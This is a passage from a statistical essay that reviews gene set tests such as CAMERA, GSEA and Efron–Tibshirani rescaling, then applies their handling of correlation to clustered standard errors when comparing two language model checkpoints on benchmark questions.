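The last step allows for the uncertainty in the estimated VIF, which is large in small experiments. Wu and Smyth give its standard deviation as roughly VIF × √(2/*d*). For a true VIF of 5.95 and six degrees of freedom, that is 3.4, so one experiment might give an estimate of 3 and the next an estimate of 9. Using the t-distribution compensates for this by raising the 5% threshold for T from 1.96 to 2.45. The estimate is much better with more samples. In simulated sets of 40 genes with 27 degrees of freedom and a true correlation of 0.05, the estimated correlations averaged 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.019.

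CAMERA's false-positive rate of 4.8% is good evidence that the correction works when no gene on the array has changed. Wu and Smyth simulated false positives only in that case, where the self-contained null is also true. But they recommend a competitive test for experiments in which thousands of genes have changed, and the competitive null can be true there too. The formula suggests that CAMERA is then too cautious, and more likely to miss a real shift than to report a false one. If genes have changed by different amounts, *s* includes the spread of the true changes as well as the noise. For example, if the true changes, measured in standard errors, have a standard deviation of 1.5, then *s* is about 1.8 instead of 1, and a nominal 5% test would wrongly reject only about 0.04% of the time in repeated experiments on new subjects.

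*Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* notes that CAMERA assumes equal variances for all genes in a set, while in many real pathways the variances differ widely. This seems a more serious problem for tests that average raw changes, as PAGE does, than for CAMERA, which rescales both the statistics and the residuals. It could matter for benchmarks, because an evaluator would probably average raw paired differences, and some questions flip much more often than others.

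### Correlation in real data and its cost in power

Genes in a set might be noticeably correlated only when the subjects are as varied as human patients. Wu and Smyth therefore compared three data sets with decreasing biological variation, using more than 3,200 published gene sets in each species. They first removed the differences between tumour subtypes or experimental groups.

| Data | Arrays | Residual degrees of freedom | Average correlation of all genes | Estimated VIFs |
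|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast tumours of six subtypes | 94 | 88 | 0.0026 | great majority significantly above 1 |
| Sorted breast cells from three people | 12 | 8 | 0.0009 | more than half significantly above 1 |
| Sorted blood stem cells from inbred mice | 35 | 23 | 0.0029 | nearly half significantly above 1 |

The average correlation was positive in 96% of the sets in the tumour data and 86% in the human cells, and the highest average in any set was 0.71. The mouse result matters most because correlation remained even though the mice within each strain were genetically identical and the biologists had sorted their cells by type. Biologists therefore have little reason to assume that correlation is absent in less controlled experiments.

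In an analysis of the tumours, CAMERA produced the short list that self-contained tests often fail to provide. Wu and Smyth compared basal-like breast cancer, the subtype with the worst prognosis, with the other five subtypes. CAMERA selected 74 of 3,269 gene sets. The top-ranked set was a published list of 580 genes that are more active in basal-like tumours. Its average correlation was only 0.039, but because the set is so large, its VIF was about 24. The difference was large enough that the p-value was still about one in a billion. Of the 35 highest-ranked sets, 30 came from breast cancer research, which had supplied only 127 of the sets in the collection. This result is reassuring, but it was not a demanding check, because earlier researchers had defined several of these sets by comparing the same subtypes.

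Estimating the correlation reduces power somewhat when the genes are independent. In one simulation, Wu and Smyth raised the activity of all 100 genes in the set by about 3.5%. Label shuffling detected this 72% of the time, and CAMERA, with 27 degrees of freedom, 70%. When only 25 of the 100 genes rose, by about 15%, the rates were 75% and 69%. They call these losses small, which is fair for 27 degrees of freedom. With six, CAMERA's power was 59% in the first case and 56% in the second, so a biologist with few samples loses considerably more power.

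The experiments with 27 degrees of freedom still had only four arrays in each of the two groups being compared. Another 22 arrays, from a third group, helped to estimate the noise and the correlation. Extra replicates of a related condition can therefore partly make up for having few replicates of the condition of interest.

Correlation between genes reduces power much more than having to estimate that correlation does. At a correlation of 0.05, CAMERA had a power of only 53% with 27 degrees of freedom, even though all 100 genes rose by about 7%, twice as much as before. No valid test can avoid most of this loss, because correlation makes the set's average noisier.

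*Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* reports a test on real data. In each of seven data sets, a method that assumed independent genes had picked out both a true gene set and a false one. The false sets resulted from a technical bias that makes a gene's apparent change depend on its length. CAMERA eliminated the false set in all seven data sets but also missed the true set in two.

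### Why the software now uses a preset correlation

Most biologists run CAMERA through limma, a package from Bioconductor, which provides free genomics software. Since the maintainers changed the default in 2016, limma has used a correlation of 0.01 for every set unless the user asks for it to be estimated for each set. This preset ranks tightly co-regulated sets higher than estimation does. Bioconductor's *Package 'limma'*, the current manual, explains that estimation rigorously controls the false-positive rate but may keep such sets from the top of the list even when they are easy to interpret biologically.

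Those sets fall in the ranking because genes that work together closely are highly correlated, which gives the set a large VIF and raises the evidence required for significance in CAMERA. Under the preset, the penalty depends only on the size of the set. The preset may help a biologist use the ranking to choose what to study next, but it weakens the guarantee that the p-values control the false positive rate. The figures below follow from the VIF formula for a set of 100 genes and a nominal rate of 5%.

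| True average correlation | VIF | False-positive rate with no correction | False-positive rate with a preset of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 1.99 | 16% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 5.95 | 42% | 26% |
| 0.10 | 10.9 | 55% | 40% |

In *major camera change from limma 3.22 to 3.28?*, a thread on Bioconductor's support forum, the limma user mski reported that a barely significant result now had a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ on identical data, and that the VIF had dropped from 7.12 to 1.85. With the correlation preset to 0.01, a VIF of 1.85 implies a set of 86 genes, so the old VIF of 7.12 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.07. If that estimate was right, the new default would reject a true null for this set about 32% of the time. A maintainer replied that they already knew the new default "will not control the type I error rate correctly" and had accepted this to improve the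 rankings.

The smaller VIF explains only part of the change in p-values. When the correlation is preset, the t-distribution doesn't have to account for uncertainty in estimating it, so limma no longer restricts the test to the residual degrees of freedom. In one run of the manual's example, which has six arrays and a set of 20 genes that truly rise, the p-value was 0.0003 with the preset correlation and 0.022 with an estimated one, even though the estimate, 0.008, was slightly lower than the preset.

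The improved rankings also need caution. When mski shuffled the sample labels, many of the same gene sets kept ranking at the top. The maintainer called this predictable, because a set of co-regulated genes is more likely than average to rank high whatever the labels. He added that many shuffles are unbalanced and so preserve part of the real difference, which makes shuffling too strict a way to choose the preset. Even so, some sets probably rank high because of correlation rather than a shift.

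*Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* analyses its three diabetes data sets with both preset and estimated correlations, so a reader can see which findings depend on the preset values. Anyone who must make a decision from one p-value, such as whether to release a model, should estimate the correlation where the data allow it.

### CAMERA's two requirements

Like ROAST, CAMERA needs replicate samples. With one patient and one control, all the residuals are zero, so CAMERA can't estimate the VIF. The same is true with one set of answers from an old model and one from a new model. A version of CAMERA in limma accepts a list of statistics with a preset correlation, so it can produce a p-value without replicates, but that p-value depends most on the correlation, which the analyst has assumed.

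CAMERA's second requirement is an average background correlation near zero, where the background means all the genes on the array. The test corrects for correlation within the group but treats the average of everything else as almost free of noise. With ρ_G for the average correlation within the group, ρ_C for that within the complement and ρ_GC for that between a gene in one and a gene in the other, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

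[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ_G]/*m* + [1 + (*M* − 1)ρ_C]/*M* − 2ρ_GC.

CAMERA's standard error leaves out the correlation within the complement (ρ_C) and between the group and the complement (ρ_GC), which can make the test reject too rarely or too often. Take a group of 100 genes and a complement of 9,900. If every pair of genes has a correlation of 0.05, the shared noise moves both averages together and cancels in the difference. CAMERA's standard error is then about two and a half times the correct size, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null about once in a million experiments and would miss all but very large shifts. If instead the correlation is 0.05 within the group and within the complement but zero between them, the complement's average has nearly as much noise as the group's. CAMERA's standard error leaves out that noise, so the test rejects a true null about 15% of the time.

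Wu and Smyth simulated a correlated background by dividing the whole genome into pathways of 200 genes, with half of each pathway rising when the other half fell. CAMERA's false-positive rate stayed correct, but the positive correlations within each half almost exactly cancelled the negative ones between the halves, so the average background correlation was still close to zero. They therefore showed that CAMERA works with a complicated background, but didn't test one in which all the genes tend to move together.

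In microarray data the requirement usually holds because biologists adjust each array's measurements to a common scale before the analysis. This normalisation removes most of the noise that raises or lowers all the genes in a sample at once, so the averages in the three real data sets are small, from 0.0009 to 0.0029. Evaluators don't usually normalise benchmark scores this way, so they would have to check the background correlation, which again requires replicates.

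## Tests that mix the two nulls

CAMERA handles correlation by estimating it, but an older and much more popular approach, the mixed test, needs no estimate. A mixed test compares the group with its complement, as a competitive test does, but gets its p-value by shuffling the subjects, as many self-contained tests do. The best-known mixed test is gene set enrichment analysis (GSEA), which Mootha and colleagues introduced in 2003 and Subramanian and colleagues revised in 2005. Geistlinger and colleagues reported in 2020 that GSEA had 16,730 citations and CAMERA had 246.

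### The running sum

GSEA ranks all the genes on the array by how strongly their activity correlates with the disease, from the most raised to the most lowered. It then goes down the list and keeps a running sum, which rises at each member of the group and falls at every other gene. In the 2003 version all the rises are equal and so are all the falls. With *m* genes in the group and *M* in the complement, each rise is 1/*m* and each fall is 1/*M*, so the sum ends at zero. The enrichment score is the sum's largest distance from zero along the way. (Wu and Lin (2009), in *Prior Biological Knowledge Based Approaches for the Analysis of Genome-Wide Expression Profiles*, give the original steps as √(*M*/*m*) and √(*m*/*M*), which only multiplies every score by a constant.)

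Here is an invented example with ten genes, five of them in the group.

| Rank | Correlation with disease | In the group? | Running sum, equal steps | Running sum, weighted steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | yes | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | yes | 0.4 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.50 | no | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.30 | yes | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.20 | yes | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.10 | no | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.05 | no | 0.2 | 0.35 |
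| 8 | −0.10 | yes | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 9 | −0.40 | no | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 10 | −0.70 | no | 0 | 0 |

With equal steps, the score is 0.6, which the sum reaches at the fifth gene. The group members up to that point, at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 5, are the leading-edge subset. A biologist can look at them to see which genes produced the score.

With equal steps, a group at ranks 3 to 7 also scores 0.6, because its sum first drops to −0.4 and then rises by 1. This is a flaw, because those genes sit in the middle of the list and have little to do with the disease. Subramanian and colleagues therefore made each rise proportional to the gene's correlation, ignoring its sign. The correlations in the example group add up to 2.0, so the first gene now adds 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. The group's score rises to 0.75, while the group in the middle stays at 0.6. In a comparison of male and female cells, this weighting raised the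 p-value of one such mid-list gene set from 0.023 to 0.54 and lowered the p-value of a set of genes that are more active in women from 0.007 to below 0.001.

GSEA doesn't use a cut-off to decide which genes changed, so it can detect many small changes in the same direction. For the oxidative phosphorylation genes in diabetic muscle, GSEA gave a p-value of 0.008, while the overlap test gave 0.08.

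### Why GSEA shuffles subjects

There are 252 ways to place five genes among ten ranks, and 90 of them give an equal-step score at least 0.6 from zero. The p-value would be 36% if every placement were equally likely, but correlation between genes makes some placements more likely than others.

Subramanian and colleagues instead shuffle the class labels among the subjects, rank all the genes again, and recalculate the score. They do this 1,000 times and compare the real score with the shuffled scores of the same sign. As in the self-contained tests, this preserves the correlation between genes, so the shuffled scores include, at the right frequency, high scores that arise only because correlated genes clump together in the ranking.

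When an experiment has too few subjects to shuffle, the GSEA software can shuffle genes instead. Subramanian and colleagues describe this option as "not strictly accurate" because it ignores correlation, and they recommend it only for generating hypotheses. A faster version of GSEA that starts from a finished ranking also shuffles genes, and biologists now use it more than the original. Like other gene-shuffling tests, it ignores correlation, so its p-values can be far too small.

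### What the shuffled data leave out

Shuffling the labels breaks the link between the disease and every gene on the array, including those outside the group. The shuffled scores therefore show how high a score can get by luck when no gene has changed, which Goeman and Bühlmann call the complete null. The competitive null is true in that case, but also in many other cases, such as when half the genes in the group and half of those outside it have changed in the same way. Goeman and Bühlmann conclude that shuffling subjects guarantees the false-positive rate under the complete null, but that the rate is "unclear" for the competitive null in general. Wu and Smyth agree, and add that it is hard to say what hypothesis such a test is testing.

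As a simplified example, suppose a disease has changed genes all over the array by different amounts, with a standard deviation of 1.5 standard errors. A biologist picks 100 independent genes at random and runs a mixed test on the group's average statistic minus the complement's. The real statistics have a standard deviation of about 1.8, but shuffling the sample labels leaves only noise, with a standard deviation of about 1. The shuffled data therefore give a standard deviation of 0.10 for the group's average, when across random groups it is actually 0.18. At a nominal 5% level, the test rejects for about 28% of random groups.

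Whether these rejections are errors depends on how the competitive null is stated. If the null is that the group is no different from a random draw, all of them are false positives. In Wu and Smyth's version, the null is that the group's average true change equals the complement's. A random group's average nearly always differs a little from the complement's, so most of the rejections are correct but uninteresting. For a fixed group whose average truly equals the complement's, shuffling subjects should give roughly the right false positive rate with this simple statistic. This argument doesn't apply to GSEA's running sum, which also depends on how the group's genes are spread over the list.

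Ebrahimpoor, Spitali and colleagues (2020) report in *Simultaneous enrichment analysis of all possible gene-sets* that Maciejewski showed the null behind GSEA and similar methods is false as soon as any gene changes, inside the group or outside it. Strictly, then, rejecting that null shows only that at least one gene changed. Debrabant proved that GSEA does test the competitive null, but under restrictive assumptions.

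The mismatch may also reduce power. Goeman and Bühlmann point out that GSEA's user guide recommended a false discovery rate of 25%, so about a quarter of the reported gene sets may be false positives. They suspect that this loose threshold was necessary because the statistic and the p-value come from different models.

### Rescaling the shuffled scores

In *On testing the significance of sets of genes*, Efron and Tibshirani (2007) drew 129 groups of 25 genes at random from the 3,226 measured in 15 patients with two classes of breast cancer. They scored each group by the average absolute value of its genes' statistics and tested the scores by shuffling the patients between classes. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 113 of the 129 groups were significant. These rejections may well be right as answers to the self-contained question, since the score uses only the genes in the group, but they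 are wrong as answers to the competitive question, because 113 random groups can't all stand out from the rest of the genes.

Their repair is to move and stretch the shuffled scores until they match the real data's overall level and spread. Let *a* and *b* be the mean and standard deviation of the single-gene scores over all genes in the real data, and *a*\* and *b*\* the same quantities in the shuffled data. A shuffled group score S\* becomes

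S\*\* = *a* + (*b*/*b*\*)(S\* − *a*\*).

In the breast cancer data, *a* was 1.17 and *b* was 0.82, while *a*\* was 0.82 and *b*\* was 0.60. A shuffled score of 0.94 becomes 1.17 + (0.82/0.60) × 0.12, or about 1.33. A real group that scores 1.2 would exceed the shuffled score before rescaling but not after it. The shuffled scores still include the effect of correlation, and rescaling restores the changes across the whole array that shuffling erased. Efron and Tibshirani acknowledge that GSEA already does part of this, because its running sum compares the group with the other genes.

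They say the rescaling improves the inference when the group is a random draw, when the real statistics are no more spread out than they would be if nothing had changed, or when the genes are uncorrelated. A biological pathway in an experiment with many changed genes meets none of these conditions. "The method is not perfect," they write, but they defend it as a necessary compromise.

The variance formula suggests that the compromise is conservative. Take 100 genes with a variance inflation factor of 5.95, and again let the true changes vary randomly across the genes with a standard deviation of 1.5. The group's average then has a variance of (5.95 + 2.25)/100 = 0.082. The rescaling multiplies the whole shuffled variance by 3.25, including the part due to correlation, which gives 3.25 × 5.95/100 = 0.193. A nominal 5% test would therefore reject only about 0.3% of the time. In the breast cancer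 data, too, the rescaled scores were somewhat more spread out than the real ones.

Efron and Tibshirani also replaced the running sum with a statistic called maxmean. It adds up the positive and negative statistics in the group separately, divides each total by the size of the whole group, and keeps the larger in absolute value. If 99 genes score −0.5 and one scores 10, the positive part is 0.1 and the negative part 0.495, so the one extreme gene doesn't decide the result. In a simulation where half of a 20-gene group rose and half fell, the average p-value was 0.018 with maxmean, 0.23 with GSEA and 0.59 with the plain average. When all 20 genes rose slightly, maxmean and the plain average did about equally well. An evaluator who expects an update to help some medical questions and hurt others has reason to prefer maxmean to an average.

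### Bounding the share of changed genes

Ebrahimpoor, Goeman and colleagues start from the share of genes in a group that truly changed. Under the self-contained null, this share is zero. Under the competitive null, as Goeman and Bühlmann word it, the share is no higher than in the complement, or equivalently, no higher than on the whole array. Both nulls therefore have the same form, that the share is at most *c*, with different values of *c*.

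Their method puts a lower bound on the share, in three steps.

1. Test whether a group contains any changed gene with the Simes test. For five genes at the 5% level, this compares the smallest p-value with 1%, the second smallest with 2%, and so on up to 5% for the largest, and rejects if any of them is at or below its threshold.
2. Declare that a group contains a changed gene only if the Simes test rejects for that group and also for every larger group that contains it. This strict rule, called closed testing, keeps the chance of even one false declaration, over all possible groups, at 5% or less.
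3. Turn the declarations into a count. Suppose a group has ten genes and the second step has rejected every subgroup of four. Each four then include a changed gene, so at most three of the ten are unchanged, and at least seven changed.

An array of 13,985 genes has 2¹³⁹⁸⁵ − 1 possible groups, but a shortcut makes the calculation fast. All the bounds hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, so a biologist may choose the group and the value of *c* after looking at the data, an exception to the rule that the group must be chosen first. The bounds can show, for example, that at least 30% of a group changed, but they can never show that a group stayed the same.

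Ebrahimpoor and colleagues applied the method to mice with a form of muscular dystrophy, in which an estimated 23.5% of all genes had changed. Of 209 gene sets from one database, 169 contained at least one changed gene, the self-contained criterion, and 11 had a share of changed genes significantly above 23.5%, the competitive criterion. One of the 11 was a set involved in oxidative damage, with 37 measured genes and a lower bound of 27% on the share that had changed, or ten genes. The 11 also included sets for inflammation and fat metabolism, both of which are known to be disrupted in the disease.

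The method needs a valid p-value for each gene, and therefore replicates. The Simes test also requires the p-values of the unchanged genes to be independent or positively correlated, which is a much weaker assumption than independence, but it can fail if many correlations are negative. The competitive half also depends on an estimate, because the true share for the whole array is unknown. Ebrahimpoor and colleagues found that the error rate usually stayed controlled with an estimate, except when the genes in the group were much more strongly correlated than the others. Many pathways have such correlations, and 100 medical questions about one patient record would too. The researchers advise choosing a meaningful value of *c* instead of estimating the overall share precisely, since the guarantee holds for any chosen value.

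A share also differs from an average because a small change in a gene counts as much as a large one, and rises don't cancel falls.

In simulations by Ebrahimpoor and colleagues, the method had about as much power as the overlap test when no gene outside the group had changed, even though it covers every possible group. It had more power when the share of changed genes was only slightly higher in the group than outside it, and less when the gap was large. The comparison favoured their method in one respect, because they corrected the overlap test for 12,252 gene sets. An evaluator with a single named group would not need that correction. All the simulated genes were independent, so the simulations did not measure power under correlation. *Combining Partial True Discovery Guarantee Procedures* (Xu, Solari and Goeman, 2024) presents a later version that has more power for groups named in advance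 and less for the others.

### How much the methods disagree

On some data, the choice of method makes little difference to the results. Efron and Tibshirani reanalysed an experiment on cancer cells with and without mutations in p53, a gene that helps to prevent tumours. Their method selected eight of 522 gene sets, including all six previously found with GSEA.

The diabetes data that first made GSEA popular gave a less reassuring result. Wu and Lin compared muscle samples from 17 people with diabetes and 17 without. They tested 133 gene sets at a 5% threshold, without correcting for multiple testing.

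| Method | Gene sets with p below 5% |
|---|---|
| Overlap test, 100 top genes on the list | 7 |
| Overlap test, top 5% of genes on the list | 60 |
| GSEA, original version | 18 |
| Efron and Tibshirani's method | 20 |
| Global test (self-contained) | 4 |

Chance alone would produce about seven. Efron and Tibshirani's method was developed from GSEA and selected almost the same number of sets, but the two agreed on only nine. The overlap test's result depended almost entirely on the cut-off. The global test found the fewest sets, even though self-contained tests usually have more power. Wu and Lin suggest that irrelevant genes in the larger sets diluted its signal.

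The benchmark by Geistlinger and colleagues includes four mixed tests, among them GSEA and Efron and Tibshirani's method. These four are the competitive methods that often found no significant gene sets. Correction for multiple testing contributed to this, since before correction competitive methods gave p-values below 5% for roughly 5% to 15% of sets. To check for false positives, Geistlinger and colleagues shuffled the labels in a leukaemia data set 1,000 times, and every method's average false positive rate was close to 5%. But shuffling creates the complete null, the only case in which nobody doubts the mixed tests, so the check does not answer Goeman and Bühlmann's objection.

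Mixed tests did better at ranking gene sets. Geistlinger and colleagues scored each method by whether it placed gene sets with known links to the disease near the top, and competitive methods, including mixed tests, clearly outscored self-contained ones. PADOG, a mixed test, scored highest, but its lead over the plain overlap test was well within chance. Geistlinger and colleagues suggest that users of competitive methods relax or skip the correction for multiple testing when they mainly want candidates for further study. That advice doesn't help an evaluator who has only one named group and so no ranking.

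## Whether correlation between benchmark items can be told from a real shift

Genomic tests handle correlation by measuring how genes vary together across replicate subjects. An evaluator who compares one old model with one new model has no replicates, but often knows which questions share a passage, a patient record or a template. The evaluator can use these clusters of related questions to correct the standard error of an average, and evaluators have begun to measure how large the correction is.

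### How much clusters widen the error

Let dᵢ be the paired difference of question *i* and d̄ the average over all *n* questions. The clustered standard error that Miller gives for d̄ amounts to

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ T_c²), where T_c is the sum of (dᵢ − d̄) over the questions in cluster *c*.

The evaluator adds the deviations within each cluster, squares each total and sums the squares. Suppose a cluster has four questions that each differ from the average by 0.5. If two are above the average and two below, the total is zero. If all four are above, the total is 2 and its square is 4, whereas the formula for independent questions gives 4 × 0.25 = 1.

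Miller compared the clustered error with the ordinary one on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Error assuming independence | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages. The variance inflation factor is the square of the ratio of clustered to unclustered standard errors, which is about 9.3 for DROP, 3.5 for MGSM and 1.2 for RACE-H. DROP has the largest factor partly because it has 16 questions per passage, compared with about three in RACE-H, and partly because its questions are more strongly correlated. If all the clusters in a benchmark were the same size, these factors would imply a correlation between questions in the same cluster of about 0.54 for DROP and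 0.09 for RACE-H.

These ratios are for the scores of single models. If a passage is equally difficult for the old and new models, subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes the correlation that its difficulty causes, so the ratios for paired differences could be much smaller. Miller gives a formula for the paired ratios but no measurements.

De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *DiagnosticIQ*, generated 5,180 multiple-choice questions about industrial maintenance from 118 rules written by engineers, or about 44 questions per rule. The p-value for the difference between the two best models was 0.15 when they compared scores question by question, and 0.51 when they averaged each model's scores within each rule and compared the averages rule by rule.

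De Silva and colleagues estimate that their questions carry as much information as about 130 independent ones, which is probably too low. The estimate uses a correlation of 0.896 between questions from the same rule. But they also report that accuracy varies between rules with a standard deviation of 0.222. For right-or-wrong answers averaging near 75% correct, that implies a correlation of at most about 0.26. Their rule-level confidence intervals are 3.2 times as wide as the question-level ones, which implies about 500 independent questions, still only a tenth of the actual number.

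Safety tests often have the same structure, because developers write many prompts from a few templates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance inflation factor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts give about as much information as 290 independent ones.

### When the category is itself the cluster

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) measured the correlation between paired differences directly. The data are the answers that ten leading models on a public leaderboard gave to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each pair of neighbours in the ranking, Kotawala treated the subjects as clusters and calculated how many questions an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the observed one. The table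 shows five of the nine pairs.

| Ranks compared | Gap in points | Correlation between the two models' scores | Correlation of paired differences within a subject | Variance inflation factor | Questions needed if independent | Questions needed with clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 0.0004 | 1.37 | 1,697 | 2,327 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.73 | 0.93 | −0.0003 | 1.00 | 778 | 778 |
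| 4 and 5 | 6.61 | 0.46 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 432 | 13,621 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.88 | 0.45 | 0.0067 | 6.74 | 5,786 | 39,009 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.0010 | 1.88 | 13,086 | 24,632 |

The models ranked fourth and fifth are the extreme case. A correlation of 0.036 is tiny, but with about 859 questions per subject it multiplies the variance by 31.5. Detecting the gap between the two models would take 432 independent questions, but with this correlation it takes 13,621, more than the benchmark's 12,032. That the benchmark is too small is uncertain, since the required number exceeded 12,032 in only 55% of cases when Kotawala resampled the 14 subjects 1,000 times.

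The figure of 13,621 also assumes that the extra questions come from new subjects. If they came from the same 14 subjects, no number of questions would be enough, because at this correlation 14 subjects provide at most as much information as about 390 independent questions.

The median inflation factor over all nine pairs is 1.88. The five pairs of models that answer similarly, with score correlations of 0.75 or more, have factors between 1.00 and 1.88. The four less similar pairs have factors between 3.5 and 31.5. A model and its updated version are usually similar, so a small update may produce little clustering by subject. Retraining the model from scratch is likely to produce more.

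Kotawala explains the large factors by saying that the gap between such models "is dominated by specific subject domains". This is also what an evaluator hopes to find by checking a category. To see why, write the paired difference of question *i* in subject *c* as

dᵢ = μ + a_c + eᵢ,

where μ is the average change over the whole benchmark, a_c is the extra change in that subject, and eᵢ is the remainder for the single question. If the 14 subjects are random draws from a long list of possible subjects, a_c is noise. Its variance τ² makes questions in the same subject correlated, and the correlation is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where σ² is the variance of eᵢ. But suppose a hospital names health, one of the 14 subjects, before seeing any results. For the hospital's engineer, the a_c of health is how much further health moved than the benchmark as a whole, and a competitive test is meant to detect exactly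 that.

For the models ranked fourth and fifth, Kotawala's figures imply that τ is about 9 points. If the gap between them were the same in every subject, chance alone would make the subject averages differ by only about 1.6 points, so the gap does vary by subject. Whether that variation counts as correlation or as a set of shifts depends on whether the evaluator treats the subjects as a sample or as a fixed list.

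Other groupings of the same questions lead to the same conclusion. When Kotawala assigned the questions to 14 clusters at random, the correlation was about zero. When the clusters were four difficulty levels, the correlation reached 0.19 for one pair, and the benchmark could no longer resolve any of the nine gaps. Any grouping along which the gap varies will produce a correlation.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how this can mislead. MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, doesn't record which problems share a source, so Qiu grouped them into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. The correlation within these groups was 0.40. From it, Qiu predicted that scores would vary 3.14 times as much when each test used all the problems from only 12 groups, and measured 2.87. The extra variation came from the changing mix of subjects and difficulties, so the close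 match is not evidence that problems in a group share anything beyond their labels. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary confidence intervals that assume independence were wide enough. Qiu calls the formula behind the prediction "an accounting identity" that fits whenever some grouping explains variance, and advises evaluators to fix the mix first and then measure correlation within smaller units that still vary. For a test of the medicine category, those units would be passages, patient records or templates within it.

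### Why one run before and one after cannot separate the two

Suppose something affects all 200 medical questions at once. Each paired difference is then

dᵢ = βᵢ + *u* + eᵢ,

where βᵢ is the true change, *u* is noise that all the medical questions share, and eᵢ is independent noise. The group's average is β̄ + *u* + ē. A true shift of −3 points with *u* = 0 produces exactly the same scores, question by question, as no shift with *u* = −3. Subtracting the average from each difference removes β̄ and *u* together, so the spread of the 200 differences contains no information about the size of *u*. Adding questions does not help, because it shrinks only ē.

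In genomics, replicate samples make it possible to tell correlation from a real shift, but comparing one old model with one new one gives only two samples. Fitting a mean to each leaves no residuals for CAMERA or ROAST to use. Shuffling the model labels can only swap the two, which reverses the sign of the result.

The clustered standard error fails more dangerously. If the evaluator analyses only the medical questions and treats them as one cluster, T_c is the sum of the deviations from the group's average, which is always zero. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, so any change, however small, looks infinitely significant.

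Qiu used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories, to show how having few clusters affects confidence intervals. Qiu drew 40 tasks at a time and calculated 95% intervals by resampling whole repositories. The intervals contained the true score 91% of the time when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and 0% with one.

Economists have the same difficulty when one state changes a law and others do not. *Cluster-robust inference with a single treated cluster using the t-test* (2025) notes that researchers have only one estimate from the affected cluster, here the state, and so can hardly tell how uncertain it is. The usual solution is to estimate the noise from the unaffected clusters. *Inference with a single treated cluster* (2020) describes a method by Conley and Taber that works with one affected cluster and infinitely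 many unaffected ones, provided that the clusters are independent and similar.

An evaluator could likewise compare the change in health with the changes in MMLU-Pro's other 13 subjects. The power of this test would depend heavily on the pair of models. If the subjects were of equal size and their changes were normally distributed, Kotawala's figures imply that the change in health would have to differ from the average change in the other subjects by about 21 points to be significant for the models ranked fourth and fifth. For the closely related models ranked first and second, 1.6 points would be enough. The evaluator has to assume that the changes in the other subjects show how much the health score varies by chance, and the comparison tests only the competitive null.

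### Three claims and the noise in each

Whether *u* matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. The fall in performance on medical questions could support any of three claims, each of which has to account for one more source of noise than the one before.

| Claim | What a repetition would draw again | Source of noise |
|---|---|---|
| The new checkpoint does worse than the old one on these 200 questions | Answers | Random choices in answering |
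| The new checkpoint does worse than the old one on medical questions like these | Answers and questions | Also the choice of passages, records and templates within medicine |
| The new training recipe produces models that do worse on medicine | Answers, questions and training runs | Also chance differences between runs of the same recipe |

The first two rows match a distinction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential questions similar to those in it. The paper evaluates 22 leading models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, confidence intervals are wider for generalized accuracy because they include uncertainty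 from the choice of questions, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

### These checkpoints on these questions

Correlation is hardly a problem for the first claim. A model normally answers each question in a separate conversation with fresh random choices, so once the checkpoints and questions are fixed, the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next. Suppose the new checkpoint systematically misreads a patient record and so fails 100 questions about it. For this claim, all 100 failures are real changes. Their noise would be correlated only if the answers shared a random event, for instance because the evaluator asked all 100 questions in one conversation or the server failed for part of the run.

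One run before and one after can therefore be enough to test this claim, and the coin-toss calculation for the six medical questions is a valid test of it. Sampling more answers to each question adds power. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the questions, as in one of Miller's examples, an evaluator with 200 questions needs about 15 answers per question from each checkpoint for an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point shift.

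*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) recommends estimating this noise by calculating the variance of the repeated answers to each question and then averaging over the questions. This is more precise than the usual method, which takes the variance of the total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five answers to each, the usual method's estimate had about 500 times the variance of Wang's. The gain comes entirely from knowing that the answers to different questions are independent.

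Answer noise can be very small. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026) reports three runs of a vision-language model that always chose its most likely answer, and the standard deviation between runs was below half a point on every task measured. With so little noise, a 3-point fall on a fixed list of questions is almost certainly real. But *VANTAGE-Bench* also warns that repeated runs on the same questions don't measure the noise from choosing those questions, so they can't show whether one model is better than another in general.

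### These checkpoints on similar questions

The hospital will ask the model about new patients, so it probably cares about the second claim. Testing that claim requires clusters within the medical questions. If the 200 medical questions concern 40 patient records, the evaluator can treat each record as a cluster and apply Miller's formula to these questions alone. The formula then works because the differences between records show how much the average would change with other records.

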